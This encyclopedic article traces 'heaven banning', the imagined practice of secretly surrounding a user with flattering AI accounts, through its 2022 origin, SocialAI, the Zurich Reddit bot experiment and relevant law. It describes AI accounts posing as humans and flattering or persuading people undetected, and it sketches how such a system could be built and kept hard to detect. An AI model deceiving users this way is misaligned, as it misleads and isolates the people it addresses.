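# Heaven banning: the idea of secretly surrounding a user with flattering AI accounts

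## June 2022: the post, the fake news story and how the ban would work

Heaven banning is an imagined way of moderating an online community. The site's operator secretly cuts a disruptive user off from everyone else, instead of removing them, and surrounds them with AI accounts that agree with and praise whatever they write. The user can still log in, post and read replies, but no real person sees their posts. The idea comes from a June 2022 Twitter post by @nearcyan, which included a fake newspaper article set two years in the future. No platform is known to have adopted it. The name, sometimes written "heavenbanning", plays on "hellbanning", an older word for what most people now call shadow banning.

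### Silent bans before 2022

A shadow ban hides a user's posts from everyone else without the user's knowledge. The user still sees them. *The Design and Operation of Digital Platform under Sociotechnical Folk Theories* (2023) classes it as non-transparent moderation, unlike a suspension, which the user knows about.

The practice is older than the web. In a 2018 history of the term, Vice found several early versions on the bulletin board systems of the 1980s, text-only services that hobbyists ran and people dialled into by modem. Administrators could set a "twit bit" on an account to restrict what an immature user could do. Boards running a program called Citadel reportedly also had a "coventry" setting, named after the British idiom for refusing to speak to someone. A self-described former administrator recalled that most people sent to coventry briefly got worse, then left for good. The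 administrator could release their messages one at a time, and a few people became useful members after noticing that only their helpful messages drew answers. Someone else remembered setting up a forum that only a known troll and the administrator could see, on a subject sure to enrage the troll, and watching the troll "wonder aloud why no one was taking the bait". These are anecdotes told on forums long afterwards. The fake forum is the closest thing in this history to heaven banning, because the troll believed a private forum was public, and only the replies were missing.

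Rich Kyanka, who created the humour site Something Awful, told Vice that its moderators invented the term "shadow ban" in 2001, used the measure rarely and as a joke, and dropped it within a year. Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, introduced hellbanning in 2012 to counter spam and abuse. Reddit, a collection of user-run forums called subreddits, used sitewide shadow bans, supposedly against spammers. In 2015 it introduced open account suspensions to replace them, but it has continued to shadow ban some accounts. Moderators of individual subreddits can also hide a user's comments with an automatic filter. In 2018 Donald Trump accused Twitter of shadow banning Republicans. People have since stretched the term to cover milder measures, such as pushing an account down in search results, but heaven banning builds on the older, stricter sense.

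Moderators hide bans to avoid a fight. Merriam-Webster's *'Shadowban' Emerges from the Dark* quotes the journalist Brian Feldman on the usual reasoning, which is that users who know they are banned may come straight back with new accounts, while users who get no replies drift away. Jeff Atwood, a co-founder of the programmers' question site Stack Overflow, had another reason to consider hidden bans. In Coding Horror's *Suspension, Ban or Hellban?*, a 2011 blog post, he described how the site's open, timed suspensions set off hours of argument about who was suspended and whether it was fair. People in charge of large communities had told him that they secretly hellbanned their worst users, and he thought it worked. But he also found such "reality-altering tricks" disingenuous, and he ended the post by insisting that everyone has a right to know what kind of ban their community uses.

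Atwood also listed tricks other than hellbanning. Some sites "slowbanned" people by delaying every page they opened, and an add-on for the publishing software Drupal could show a chosen user random errors. So by 2011 an operator could already falsify one person's experience of a site, as well as hide that person's posts from everyone else.

A hellbanned user is, as Atwood put it, effectively a ghost, and is likely to get bored or frustrated and leave. Heaven banning also isolates the user but replaces the silence with praise, hence the pun. This changes the purpose of the ban, because praise encourages the target to stay. A hellban is over once the target gives up, while the operator of a heaven ban has to keep supplying flattering replies for as long as the target keeps coming back. Someone in the position of Citadel's reformed troublemakers would learn nothing from it, since rants would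 earn as much approval as helpful messages.

### The post and the fake article

*Under the banning of heaven*, a 2022 essay in the Australian science magazine *Cosmos*, dates the post to the beginning of June and names its author as Asara Near. It quotes the post's central claim, that heaven banning "is entirely feasible with the current state of AI/LLMs". LLMs, or large language models, are AI systems that are trained on text and can write replies. The best known in 2022 was OpenAI's GPT-3.

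The post included a screenshot of what looked like a page from the online *New York Times*, with the headline "Reddit's new 'Heaven Banning' Policy Proves Controversial". In the story, a man named Albert Tallan loses his job and takes his frustration out on various subreddits. At first other users call him a troll and mock his grammar, but the mockery slowly gives way to lavish praise, and he comes to think of himself as a pillar of the forums he visits. In reality, nobody else can see his comments. His admirers are bots, codenamed "angels" by Reddit's staff, and only he can see their replies. The story calls this a "parallel fictional Reddit".

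The only sign that the story is fake is its date, 8 August 2024, a little over two years after the post. According to Cosmos, Near presumably made the screenshot too, and it is a provocation disguised as science fiction. The screenshot was convincing enough that when @nearcyan posted it again in August 2024, a user proposed a correction stating that the article does not exist (Birdwatch Archive, *Birdwatch Note*, 2024).

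The victim, Tallan, is an unemployed man with bad grammar, not a stalker or a spammer, and it is hard to read about his new popularity without pitying him a little.

### How the ban would work

The story outlines a system without engineering details, so readers have to infer them from how shadow bans already worked and what language models could do in 2022.

The site would first pick its targets. Cosmos supposes that Reddit would rely on users' existing votes on each other's comments, which would probably be enough to identify someone as unpopular as Tallan. But automatic flagging makes mistakes. *Reddit Shadowbans*, a first-hand account on the programmers' site DEV Community, describes how Reddit locked a user's account for security after the user edited a comment while using a commercial VPN, a service that masks where a connection comes from. The user changed the password and got back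 in, then discovered that Reddit had also shadow banned the account. In a case that came to light in 2019, another Reddit user spent about a year under an accidental shadow ban before contacting support. The lack of replies eventually gives such users a clue, but a user heaven banned by mistake would have no such clue, because everything would seem to be going unusually well.

Hiding the posts is the easy part. The server marks the account and leaves its posts out of the pages it builds for everyone else. Forum software has been able to do this for years. Vice mentions vBulletin's "global ignore", which puts a user on every other member's ignore list.

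To write the fake accounts' replies, the server sends each of the target's posts to a language model, with enough of the thread to make sense of it and an instruction to answer as an admiring member of the forum. It stores the replies, along with a second, flattering vote score, so that only the target sees them. The replies must also arrive at a human pace. In 2020 a GPT-3 bot passed as a person for more than a week on AskReddit, a subreddit with over 30 million users. According to The Next Web (2020), someone first became suspicious because the bot posted about once a minute.

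Conversations with real people are harder to handle, and the story does not address them. If Tallan replies to a real user, that user cannot see the comment and will never respond. Either Tallan gets no reply, and may eventually notice that certain regulars never speak to him, or the software forges replies under the real user's name. An entirely invented Reddit would avoid the problem, but the model would then have to write every thread on the site, not just the compliments.

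The change of tone has to be gradual, as it is in the story, because someone used to insults would suspect a prank if everyone suddenly admired them. The system could at first let some hostile replies through or write mild objections itself, then raise the share of friendly replies over the following weeks. A bot that argues for a while before conceding might well flatter the user more than one that agrees from the start.

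Finally, the AI accounts need to stay consistent. An account that mentions having two children cannot later claim to be childless, and if it praised the target's views on tax last month, its later posts should reflect that. GPT-3 could process only a few thousand tokens (fragments of words) at a time, far too few for months of forum history. The operator would therefore have to keep notes on every invented person and include the relevant ones in each request to the model.

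Even if a system managed all this, users could still detect the ban. According to Vice, people on Something Awful could easily uncover a shadow ban by logging out and looking for their own posts. The same check would expose a heaven ban, because both the posts and the admirers would be missing. Checking from a second account would also work. Spammers already use control accounts to see whether their comments are still up, and Reddit users have a subreddit where a bot tells them whether they are shadow banned. The operator could try to show the false version to every visitor on the target's home connection, but the target could get around that by using a phone on a mobile network.

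Friends are even harder to control. A target who mentions a popular comment to a friend, or sends them the link, will soon hear that there is nothing there. This makes heaven banning easier to discover than shadow banning, since people are more likely to show off a post with three hundred approving replies than one with none. But a shadow-banned user has a reason to look for an explanation, while someone receiving praise has very little. It is not obvious which effect would be stronger.

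### What it would have cost

The post claimed that all this was already feasible, and bots' writing was nearly good enough. The AskReddit bot lasted a week in front of a huge audience, although once suspicion arose, another Reddit user recognised its style as that of a known GPT-3 text generator. It was also feasible to match a particular community's voice. In the same month as @nearcyan's post, Mellor (2022) reported in *Fortune* that the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had trained a bot on 134.5 million posts from the politics board of 4chan, a forum notorious for abuse, and let it run among the site's users.

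The remaining question is how much the replies would cost. OpenAI charged for GPT-3 by the token, and its *Pricing* (2022) put 1,000 tokens at about 750 words. If the AI accounts wrote 200 replies a day at 350 tokens each, they would use 70,000 tokens a day. Each reply would be roughly 260 words, which is long for a forum comment. Davinci, the most powerful version of GPT-3, cost 6 cents per 1,000 tokens until 1 September 2022, when OpenAI lowered the price to 2 cents (OpenAI, 2022). Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) puts GPT-5.6 Luna, a small recent model, at $1.20 per million output tokens from the end of July 2026.

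| Model and date | Price per million tokens written | Cost per day | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Davinci, June 2022 | $60 | $4.20 | $1,533 |
| GPT-3 Davinci, September 2022 | $20 | $1.40 | $511 |
| GPT-3 Babbage, June 2022 | $1.20 | 8.4 cents | $31 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, July 2026 | $1.20 | 8.4 cents | $31 |

Babbage was the second weakest of the four GPT-3 models. Luna happens to cost the same now as Babbage did in June 2022, so the price hasn't fallen, but 8.4 cents now buys a better model.

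These sums are too low because they count only the model's output. OpenAI also charges for input, which here includes the thread and the notes on each character. If each reply needs 1,000 tokens of input, the daily cost per banned user rises by $12 to $16.20 with Davinci at its June 2022 rate, and by 4 cents to about 12 cents with Luna at 20 cents per million input tokens. For 10,000 banned users, the daily bill would have been $162,000 in June 2022, against about $1,240 at the 2026 price. Near's claim therefore holds for a handful of trolls, but heaven banning across all of Reddit would have been very expensive in 2022, even before engineering costs.

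### Cosmos on the appeal and the danger

The Cosmos essay at first praised the idea because the troll gets to be the wisest person on a private Reddit while the rest of the community carries on in peace. "It's genius," it says, before adding, "If only it were real." The essay took Near's technical claim at face value, arguing that the only obstacle was that nobody had yet done the work, and suggested that by 2024 heaven banning could be a broadly accepted way to isolate trolls.

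Despite its enthusiasm, the essay then warns that "any technology deployed against anyone can be deployed against everyone". It argues that Facebook already selected what people saw to suit their emotional state, and lacked only a way to produce an endless supply of fake but agreeable posts. Cosmos goes on to imagine a few billion contented users, each isolated with their own opinions and unable to tell that they are.

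This is right about what is possible, since the mechanism would work on anyone, not just trolls. It is less clear whether a company would want to do it. Other people would no longer see these users' posts, and a social network depends on what its users write for each other, but the users would still see advertisements. Cost was a real obstacle in 2022, when serving a billion users at the rates above would have cost some $16 billion a day. At Luna's price, the same service would cost around $45 billion a year, which is still enormous but no longer absurd.

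Cosmos suggests that users who suspect they have been heaven banned can test this by posting nonsense. It says language models respond poorly when a conversation turns random or changes subject abruptly, so accounts that ignore the nonsense or reply with more of it are probably bots. This was reasonable advice for GPT-3, but current models can follow an abrupt change of subject or ask what the poster meant. Even in 2022 the test was flawed, because real people also ignore nonsense. A better sign of a heaven ban would be many strangers praising the nonsense.

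## 2022 to 2024: how the term spread, and an app that offered the experience openly

There are few well-documented uses of the term from the two and a half years after the post, and writers did not all mean the same thing by it. In 2022 Cosmos, like @nearcyan, described it as a way to deal with trolls. A year later another magazine described a different target.

### A trap for bots

The New Atlantis, an American journal about technology and society, used the term in a summer 2023 essay on the "dead internet theory", a half-serious belief that bots have already replaced most people online. The essay imagines life in 2026, when cheap bots pass for people everywhere and platforms' moderation systems automatically "heaven-ban" any account they take for a bot. The platforms feed the account pleasing, realistic fake content to keep it busy and out of the real network. The systems sometimes heaven-ban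 a person by mistake, and people begin to fear that they are living in their "own personalized dead Internet".

This is closer to a spam trap than to a punishment. A bot takes no pleasure in praise, so the fake replies work only if its owner counts replies as success and sees no reason to open a new account. The platforms also have a better excuse for secrecy than Reddit had with Albert Tallan, the troll in the fake article, since they don't owe a spam bot an explanation. Cosmos had worried that companies would deliberately extend heaven banning to everyone, whereas in the New Atlantis sketch ordinary people are heaven banned by accident, and even those who aren't come to fear that they are, because they can't be sure.

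The essay also mentions Reddit co-founder Steve Huffman's admission that the team at first flooded the site with fake accounts to make it look busy and to show newcomers what sort of posts belonged there. So the company in @nearcyan's story really had once surrounded its users with invented people, although everyone saw the same ones.

Two essays are too few to tell how many people knew the word by then.

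### The fake article's date arrives

On 8 August 2024, the date printed on the fake article, @nearcyan posted a fake *New York Times* image on X (formerly Twitter). The time encoded in the post's ID number is 21:41 UTC. About 86 seconds later, @nearcyan admitted in a second post that the image was fake.

At 13:04 UTC the next day, an X user proposed a Community Note on the post, a correction that other users rate before X decides whether to display it. The copy on Birdwatch Archive (2024), a site that archives such notes, links to @nearcyan's admission. The note's writer classed the post as both manipulated media and misleading satire. Other users rated the note 26 times over the following day or so, but it is uncertain whether X ever showed it publicly, because the archived copy does not record this.

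The image was probably the one from 2022, but this is also uncertain because the archive kept no copy. If it was, the fake had become harder to spot, because the date that once gave it away now made it look like that day's news.

### SocialAI

Less than six weeks later, an app let people try something similar. According to Know Your Meme, an online encyclopedia of internet culture, the developer Michael Sayman released SocialAI on 16 September 2024. The free iPhone app looks much like Twitter, but every account except the user's own is a bot.

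New users choose a name, write a short bio and pick the types of followers they want. Axios' *Your own private bot-world* (2024) lists supporters, fans, trolls, haters, "doomers" and the "brutally honest" among the choices. Replies to a post arrive at once, from bots whose names match their roles. Dylan Doubt casts doubt on everything, and TechRadar's *SocialAI makes you the most important* describes Practical Patty, who gives advice, and Debate Diva, who argues. PC Gamer's *I've tried the new deliberately anti-social AI-only social media app* describes picking five types and then getting replies to every post in groups of five. Sayman, who had worked at Facebook, Google and Roblox, told Axios that he was still the app's only developer and that it ran on OpenAI's models and a few others.

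Sayman has described the app's purpose in different ways. At launch he wrote that he wanted to "help people feel heard". He told Axios that using it was like keeping a diary or writing a letter you will never send, but with instant feedback. He had tired of ordinary social media as his following grew, because he felt pressure to conform and collect likes. In *I tried the "social media" app where everyone has 1 million followers*, he told the reporter Utterback that the app was a utility that should challenge users' ideas, not validate them. But on the App Store's *SocialAI* page, he advertises infinite replies from millions of followers, the feeling of being "the main character" and the "boost" of constant AI company. Sayman also told Axios that most people choose debaters, contrarians and realists over fans, but he gave no figures.

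SocialAI users get roughly what Tallan got, a crowd of bots and no people, but they haven't been heaven banned. According to the App Store page, the app has no real users, the followers are fictional and posts stay private. People install it knowing this, and they can ask for critics. They can also still talk to friends on other sites, whereas Reddit, in the fake article, cuts Tallan off from the people he is trying to reach.

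Being able to choose critics may matter less than it seems. PC Gamer's reviewer complained that "even critics and cynics are yes men", and found that trolls and haters were available only to users who got five other people to sign up. Know Your Meme also reported that the bots were exceptionally polite, even when users asked for trolls. But a bot named Negative Ned called Utterback's first post "more noise in a sea of mediocrity", and when he argued first for strict government regulation of social media and then for none, the bots offered both support and objections.

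Reviewers disagreed about whether the app was worth using. VICE's *Lonely?* called the bots yes-men, and a Verge critic quoted by Axios thought the app seemed like "sort of a joke". One Twitter user's joke that tech bros had invented "social networks without sociability or networking" got 6,800 likes in a day. PC Gamer's reviewer told the bots about feeling depressed, and one suggested going for coffee together, which only made things sadder. But Beebom's *SocialAI Is a New AI Bot-Powered Twitter Clone* recommended the app, largely because it was funny, and Utterback found it fairly fun and useful for bouncing ideas around.

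People who downloaded SocialAI viewed it more favorably than people who only heard about it. Three days after launch it averaged 4.3 stars out of 5 from 25 ratings, and it has since averaged 4.2 from 353. Know Your Meme's *'SocialAI,' A Controversial Twitter-like App Filled With Solely Bots, Explained* found App Store reviewers who valued it as an interactive diary and some who called it therapeutic, while others thought the novelty wore off. Few people install an app like this unless the idea already appeals to them, so the ratings are weak evidence of what anyone else would think.

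Sara Megan Kay, who writes about life with an AI companion, told Axios that the app was great for brainstorming, but that some users might take it too seriously or "have delusions of grandeur". Tallan's belief that he is a pillar of his forums is a delusion of this kind, but in his case the site created it deliberately.

### What a week with the bots was like

Yu, Wu and Lan (2026) provide the fullest evidence on SocialAI in *When Nobody Around Is Real*, a paper for CHI, a large conference on how people use computers. They first collected 971 comments about the app from Reddit, Twitter, Instagram, YouTube, the App Store and news sites. Removing duplicates, unusable entries and Sayman's own comments left 883, which two people sorted into categories with close agreement.

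| Subject of the comments | Count | Largest groups |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | 238 | Bots taking over the internet (86), false companionship (72) |
| Brief praise or rejection | 163 | Praise (96), rejection (67) |
| Technical faults | 102 | Unrealistic replies (43), no access or no replies (40) |
| Reasons for using it | 86 | Emotional, including curiosity and loneliness (76), practical (10) |
| Feeling supported | 36 | Confidence (13), comfort (10) |

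These counts add up to 625, so at least 258 of the 883 comments are in none of the categories. The rest mention risks most often, but among people who gave only a brief verdict, more liked the idea than disliked it. Many of the commenters may never have opened the app. Yu and colleagues point out that influencers, reviewers and critics shape much of what people write online about a new product, so they also ran a diary study.

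The researchers recruited 20 people through a US university and by word of mouth. None had used SocialAI before, and 13 were aged 18 to 24. For a $10 gift card each, they used the app daily for a week and logged each day how long they spent on it, why they used it, how they felt and whether it affected the rest of their day. The researchers counted how often particular experiences came up. The numbers below count mentions rather than people, so one participant could account for several.

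Participants most often said they enjoyed feeling supported, which had 24 mentions. One complained to the bots about exam stress and found their replies encouraging. Useful answers had 20 mentions, and examples included restaurant tips and a reminder to someone weighing up careers to think about job satisfaction. Feeling popular had 17 mentions, including one from a participant who felt "like a celebrity" when many replies arrived. The range of opinions had 14 mentions.

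Complaints were about twice as common, with 148 mentions against 75. More than half of them, 80, were about sameness. Bots replied at the same time and repeated each other, sometimes word for word. One woman changed her follower types hoping for different replies, got much the same ones and felt she had wasted her time that day. Another participant missed the arguments that real groups have. He wrote that the bots only ever agreed with him, which made him lose the desire to communicate. Know Your Meme had reported an update that let bots talk to each other, but one participant still saw no real interaction between them.

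These participants noticed the repetition within a week, whereas Cosmos had assumed in 2022 that GPT-3 could vary its praise enough to keep a troll from ever noticing that the surrounding accounts were AI. But a single developer built the participants' app, and a large platform could put more work into each character.

Shallow emotional contact came next, with 41 mentions. A PhD applicant who wanted sympathy got "grand theories", and another man wrote on the fifth day that he felt "lonelier than without using" the app. Users also got too many replies to read, and answering one brought more. A woman in her late thirties or early forties hated how the bots kept checking whether she had followed their suggestions. Another user felt guilty that the bots were generating endless replies for his amusement.

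Some complaints about SocialAI would not apply to a heaven ban. For instance, several people wanted to browse other people's conversations, but SocialAI gave them little to read unless they posted first. A heaven-banned Reddit user could still read all the real threads.

A more serious problem with applying the study to heaven banning is that everyone in it knew about the bots. Yu and colleagues cite earlier work by Yin and colleagues, who found that people feel less heard when they know a reply comes from AI. Someone who believed the praise was human might enjoy it more, and for longer, but the study could not test this. A week with 20 mostly young newcomers is also weak evidence about people who would choose such an app and stay. Some participants came away more motivated to spend time with real people.

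### Copies of friends, and the problem of suspicion

Reviewers mostly compared SocialAI with the dead internet theory, but a variant of heaven banning also came up in the comments Yu and colleagues collected. One commenter predicted that in about five years an AI model could learn to imitate each of a user's friends from their old posts. The user might discover this by mentioning to a friend in person something the friend had never written. The commenter therefore suggested letting friends keep seeing and answering the user's posts, while the site hid their real answers from the user and substituted imitations. Nobody would notice the switch, because the friends would still know about things the user had posted, such as holiday photos.

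@nearcyan's version requires none of this, because Tallan's admirers are strangers and the bots have nobody to imitate. In the commenter's version, if the friends can still see everything the user posts, a troll's insults still reach them, so the arrangement no longer works as a ban. It would also be less seamless than the commenter thought, because sooner or later a friend would ask about a joke the user had never seen, or the user would answer a comment the friend had never made.

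The New Atlantis essay had already imagined bots that studied people's posts and posed as their old online friends, but it treated this as a separate danger from heaven bans. Yu and colleagues define heaven banning only in terms of bots posing as friends and do not mention trolls or moderators. They quote just one comment describing it and give no date for that comment, so this is evidence that the meaning could shift, but not that most people had come to use the term this way.

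Another commenter doubted that heaven banning would fool anybody. This person argued that constant agreement and praise would make anyone "immediately suspicious", because people on social media expect heated disagreements, insults and stupid opinions. Yu and colleagues group this comment with complaints that SocialAI is an echo chamber. But SocialAI's users know the other accounts are bots, so the objection makes sense only when the bots are secret.

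The slow change of tone in the fake article partly answers the commenter, because it hides the transition. But once the change is complete, Tallan hears only praise, which is unusual on Reddit, and a person with the commenter's expectations would start to wonder by then.

A more convincing system would have to keep some of his opponents permanently. To make apps like SocialAI less tiring, Yu and colleagues similarly recommend bots with truly different views that debate each other, fewer replies at a time, and natural delays between replies. Commenters had also asked for delays, and for replies of different lengths. These changes would improve an app whose users know what it is, but would also make a secret version harder to detect.

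## 2025 and 2026: undisclosed bots on real platforms, and the law on secret bans

SocialAI's users knew that every reply came from a bot, so the app could not show whether a heaven ban would stay secret. Several later cases bear on that question more directly. Researchers hid AI accounts among real Reddit users for four months, another team sent chatbots to people who had posted abuse, and cognitive scientists measured how often people mistake a chatbot for a person. Each resembles part of the idea, but none is a heaven ban, because nobody lost contact with real people and no platform supplied the bots.

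### The Zurich experiment

On r/changemyview, a subreddit with about 3.8 million members, people post an opinion and ask others to argue against it. A commenter who changes the poster's mind gets a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts in these debates. They told the moderators only afterwards, and the moderators announced it publicly on 26 April 2025.

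The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes the researchers' method. Their software looked for new posts that a language model could answer without knowledge of events after 2023, and randomly assigned each post one of three kinds of reply. For a generic reply, the models saw only the post. For a personalised one, another model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed the person's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. For the third kind, the team trained a version of GPT-4o on comments that had earned deltas, so that it would sound like a regular. The software wrote 16 candidate replies each time, and a model picked one by knockout tournament. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content, and the winning reply went up after a random delay of at least 10 minutes, which avoided the speed that had given away the AskReddit bot.

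The accounts posed as, among others, a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. According to Ho in the Washington Post report *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*, the team had tried to launch 34 accounts, but shadow bans silenced 21 of them within two weeks. The other 13 together posted 10 to 15 comments a day, and the moderators estimated the total at about 1,700 comments.

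| Kind of reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| In the community's style | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Ordinary human comments | 3% | 2% to 3% |

On these figures, the bots were three to six times as persuasive as the humans. But the team replied to 1,061 posts and excluded those that later disappeared, leaving 478. If people who disliked the replies were more likely to delete their posts, the rates are too high. A delta is also a public concession, and the change of mind may not last. Bots that profiled the posters did one percentage point better, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) is firmer evidence that AI can be more persuasive than people. It reports four preregistered experiments with consenting participants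 who did not know whether their partner was human.

For heaven banning, the draft's persuasion rates matter less than its claim that no user of the forum ever suggested AI had written the comments. A Reddit spokesperson said the company had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. But a platform that ran a heaven ban would own the bots, so it would only have to fool its users.

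Even so, the Zurich bots had an easier task than Albert Tallan's admirers. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of the bots' comments, which Reddit had allowed the moderators to release. The comments were spread over 1,515 threads, so the bots rarely had to sustain a conversation, let alone stay consistent with one reader for months. They also had little occasion to flatter anyone, because the forum requires direct replies to challenge the poster. 93% of the comments contained disagreement or correction, although 73% also conceded something. The experiment did show that invented identities can go unremarked, since 43% of the comments claimed a personal identity of some kind.

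Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The company banned the accounts and announced formal legal demands against the university and the team. The university had already formally warned the lead researcher, but at first it defended the study. In a reply that the moderators quoted, it called the risks minimal and the insights important, and declined to block publication (the text is in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025)). Within days the researchers decided not to publish. The ethics committee had advised them beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice is not binding. The committee said it would review such studies more strictly in future.

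The researchers apologised for the disruption but said the test would not have worked if people had known about it. One moderator, Logan MacGregor, told Ho that the forum had been "a safe human place for the exchange of ideas". Sara Gilbert, who directs a research lab on online communities at Cornell University, asked whether the forum's members would still trust that they weren't talking to bots. The New Atlantis had imagined this kind of doubt in 2023.

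### Chatbots for people who post abuse

Few moderators have the patience to reason with abusive users. A heaven ban would use bots to keep these users occupied, whereas *Taming toxic talk* (Foote, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used bots to try to improve their behavior.

The researchers approached the moderators of 58 subreddits, and seven communities agreed to take part. Between August 2023 and April 2024, the team wrote to people whose comments had been scored as toxic by an automatic classifier and also removed, asking whether they would talk to a chatbot about their behaviour online. Of the 7,393 people invited, 893 agreed, without payment. The researchers randomly assigned some of them to a control group that had no conversation, and the rest talked to bots running on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Depending on the group, the bot told stories, cited the community's rules or asked people to reflect.

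The 553 conversations had a median of three messages from each side. In the first wave, the bots asked people to explain the comment that had got them into trouble, and many found this condescending. In that wave, 29% of conversations turned hostile and 12% included some self-reflection. After the team made the bots more casual and the questions broader, hostility fell to 11% and reflection rose to 34%. Some people thanked the bot or promised to do better. But over the following weeks, neither wave differed significantly from its control group in how toxic people's comments were, how often moderators removed those comments, or how much people posted.

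A heaven ban would need users to keep posting to the bots, whether or not their behavior improved. The study gives some reason to doubt that they would, because people who tried to troll the chatbots soon got bored and gave up. Foote and colleagues suggest that bots that never lose their temper offer little to someone who wants a reaction. Praise might be just as unsatisfying to a troll who wants outrage. But the people in the study, like SocialAI's users, knew they were talking to software.

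Other participants were more like Tallan. One said they were lonely and had been insulted when they asked for help online, and wished someone had left a kind comment instead. A person like that might well stay for the flattery, but would also be the easiest to help without deceiving them.

### Can people tell?

Researchers usually test whether a language model can pass as human with a three-party Turing test, in which a judge chats by text with a person and a model at the same time and then decides which is the person. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* describes a set of these tests with nearly 500 participants. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who knew internet slang, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time after five minutes, compared with 36% when it had no character to play. The team later allowed 15 minutes, and judges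 still chose GPT-5 over the real person 59% of the time, according to Dolan's *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* (2026).

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected Finnish to be harder for a model because there is less Finnish text to train on and everyday speech differs a lot from the written language. In May 2026 they ran 36 games with ChatGPT 5.2. Seventeen of the final verdicts were right, 16 were wrong and three were too uncertain to count. The judges' favourite clue was colloquial Finnish, which they took as a sign of a human in 23 rounds, and they were right in two of them. Questions aimed at the known weaknesses of language models worked better, but there were only 24 such rounds and the advantage could be due to chance.

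The Finnish model wrote its own instructions for passing as a person, which told it to avoid "continual friendly validation". A heaven ban has to provide that validation, so these results may not carry over to bots that must praise everything. On the other hand, every judge knew that one of the two was a machine and was trying to find it, whereas Tallan had no reason to look for one.

He also faced a crowd, while most of these tests involve a single bot. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people saw a real group discussion and one written by a model, either GPT-4o or Llama 3 70B, and identified the real one 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem* (Sun, Gaskin and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier fake crowds on Reddit, in subreddits where bots running on GPT-2, an older model than GPT-3, imitated ordinary users talking to each other. These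 subreddits were openly artificial and were busiest around 2021, a year before @nearcyan's post.

The nonsense test that Cosmos proposed in 2022 is now of little use because models react to nonsense so differently. Arena, a site that compares AI models, published results from a benchmark of 100 questions that use real technical terms but make no sense. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91% of them and GPT-4o-mini 2%, though newer models have appeared since. The benchmark tested ordinary assistants, whereas the operator of a heaven ban would tell its bots to admire whatever the target wrote, so even a model that could spot the nonsense might praise it.

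Platforms can look for bots in ways that users can't, and some remove them in bulk. In July 2026 X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that the company had removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to reply automatically. Search Engine Journal's *X Live-Tweets Its Fight Against Chatbot Spam In Real-Time* collects Bier's posts about the removals. Most of the accounts posted shallow commentary about AI to build an audience and attract paid promotions, and one persistent spammer had changed methods 40 times in six months. Bier said that automated replies with no human involved went against X's mission. X would be contradicting this public position if it ran such accounts itself.

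X wrongly flagged one person as a spammer, but the person received a notice, asked for a review and got the account back about 12 hours later. A heaven-banned user would receive no notice and so could not ask for a review.

### The law

In the European Union, a site could not legally keep a heaven ban secret if it hid the target's posts because they were illegal or broke its rules. Article 17 of the Digital Services Act requires hosting services of every size to give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons no later than the start of such a restriction. The statement must cover the facts, any use of automated tools and the ways to appeal. The Act's preamble names shadow banning as a form of restricted visibility.

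The site might argue that Article 17 did not apply because Tallan was unpopular but had broken no rule. But Article 14 requires services to set out in their terms any restrictions they place on what users post, so an unwritten policy of hiding unpopular people would be a problem under that article. Article 17 exempts deceptive commercial content posted in bulk, so The New Atlantis's version of heaven banning, a trap for spam bots, could be legal in cases where @nearcyan's is not.

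A court has already applied Article 17 to a shadow ban. Danny Mekić, a doctoral researcher, sued X after it made his account harder to find. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court ruled against X, holding that it had not properly explained the restriction.

The fake replies fall under a second law, the EU's AI Act. Article 50 requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this duty, and the European Commission did not include it when it proposed delaying other parts of the Act in November 2025. Article 50 exempts systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime, but not systems for moderating a forum. The Act also bans purposefully manipulative techniques that distort people's behaviour and impair their decisions, as Jaidka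 and Ahmed note. It is less certain that this ban would cover flattery, because it also depends on significant harm.

A label does not always change how people respond to a bot. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a study with 1,500 participants, telling people that they were talking to an AI left its persuasive effect about the same, but telling them that it was trying to persuade them cut the effect by about 7 points on the study's attitude scale. A label would probably do more damage to a heaven ban, because Tallan's pleasure depends on believing that his admirers are real, while a good argument is equally good whoever makes it.

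American law gives platforms more freedom to hide posts. No federal law matches Article 17, and Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from most lawsuits over removing or hiding users' posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that choosing which posts to show in a feed can be protected speech. However, Section 230 covers what other people post, and the bots' replies would be the platform's own words.

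California has had a law against undisclosed bots since 2019, but it applies only when the operator means to deceive people in order to sell something or influence a vote, so it usually wouldn't cover simple flattery. A newer Californian law, in force since January 2026, could fit better. It covers "companion chatbots", which can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over time, and requires a clear notice whenever a reasonable person would mistake one for a human. Its drafters had companion apps in mind, but a bot that befriended Tallan on a forum for two years might well meet the definition.

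## 2025 and 2026: flattering chatbots and the comparison with heaven banning

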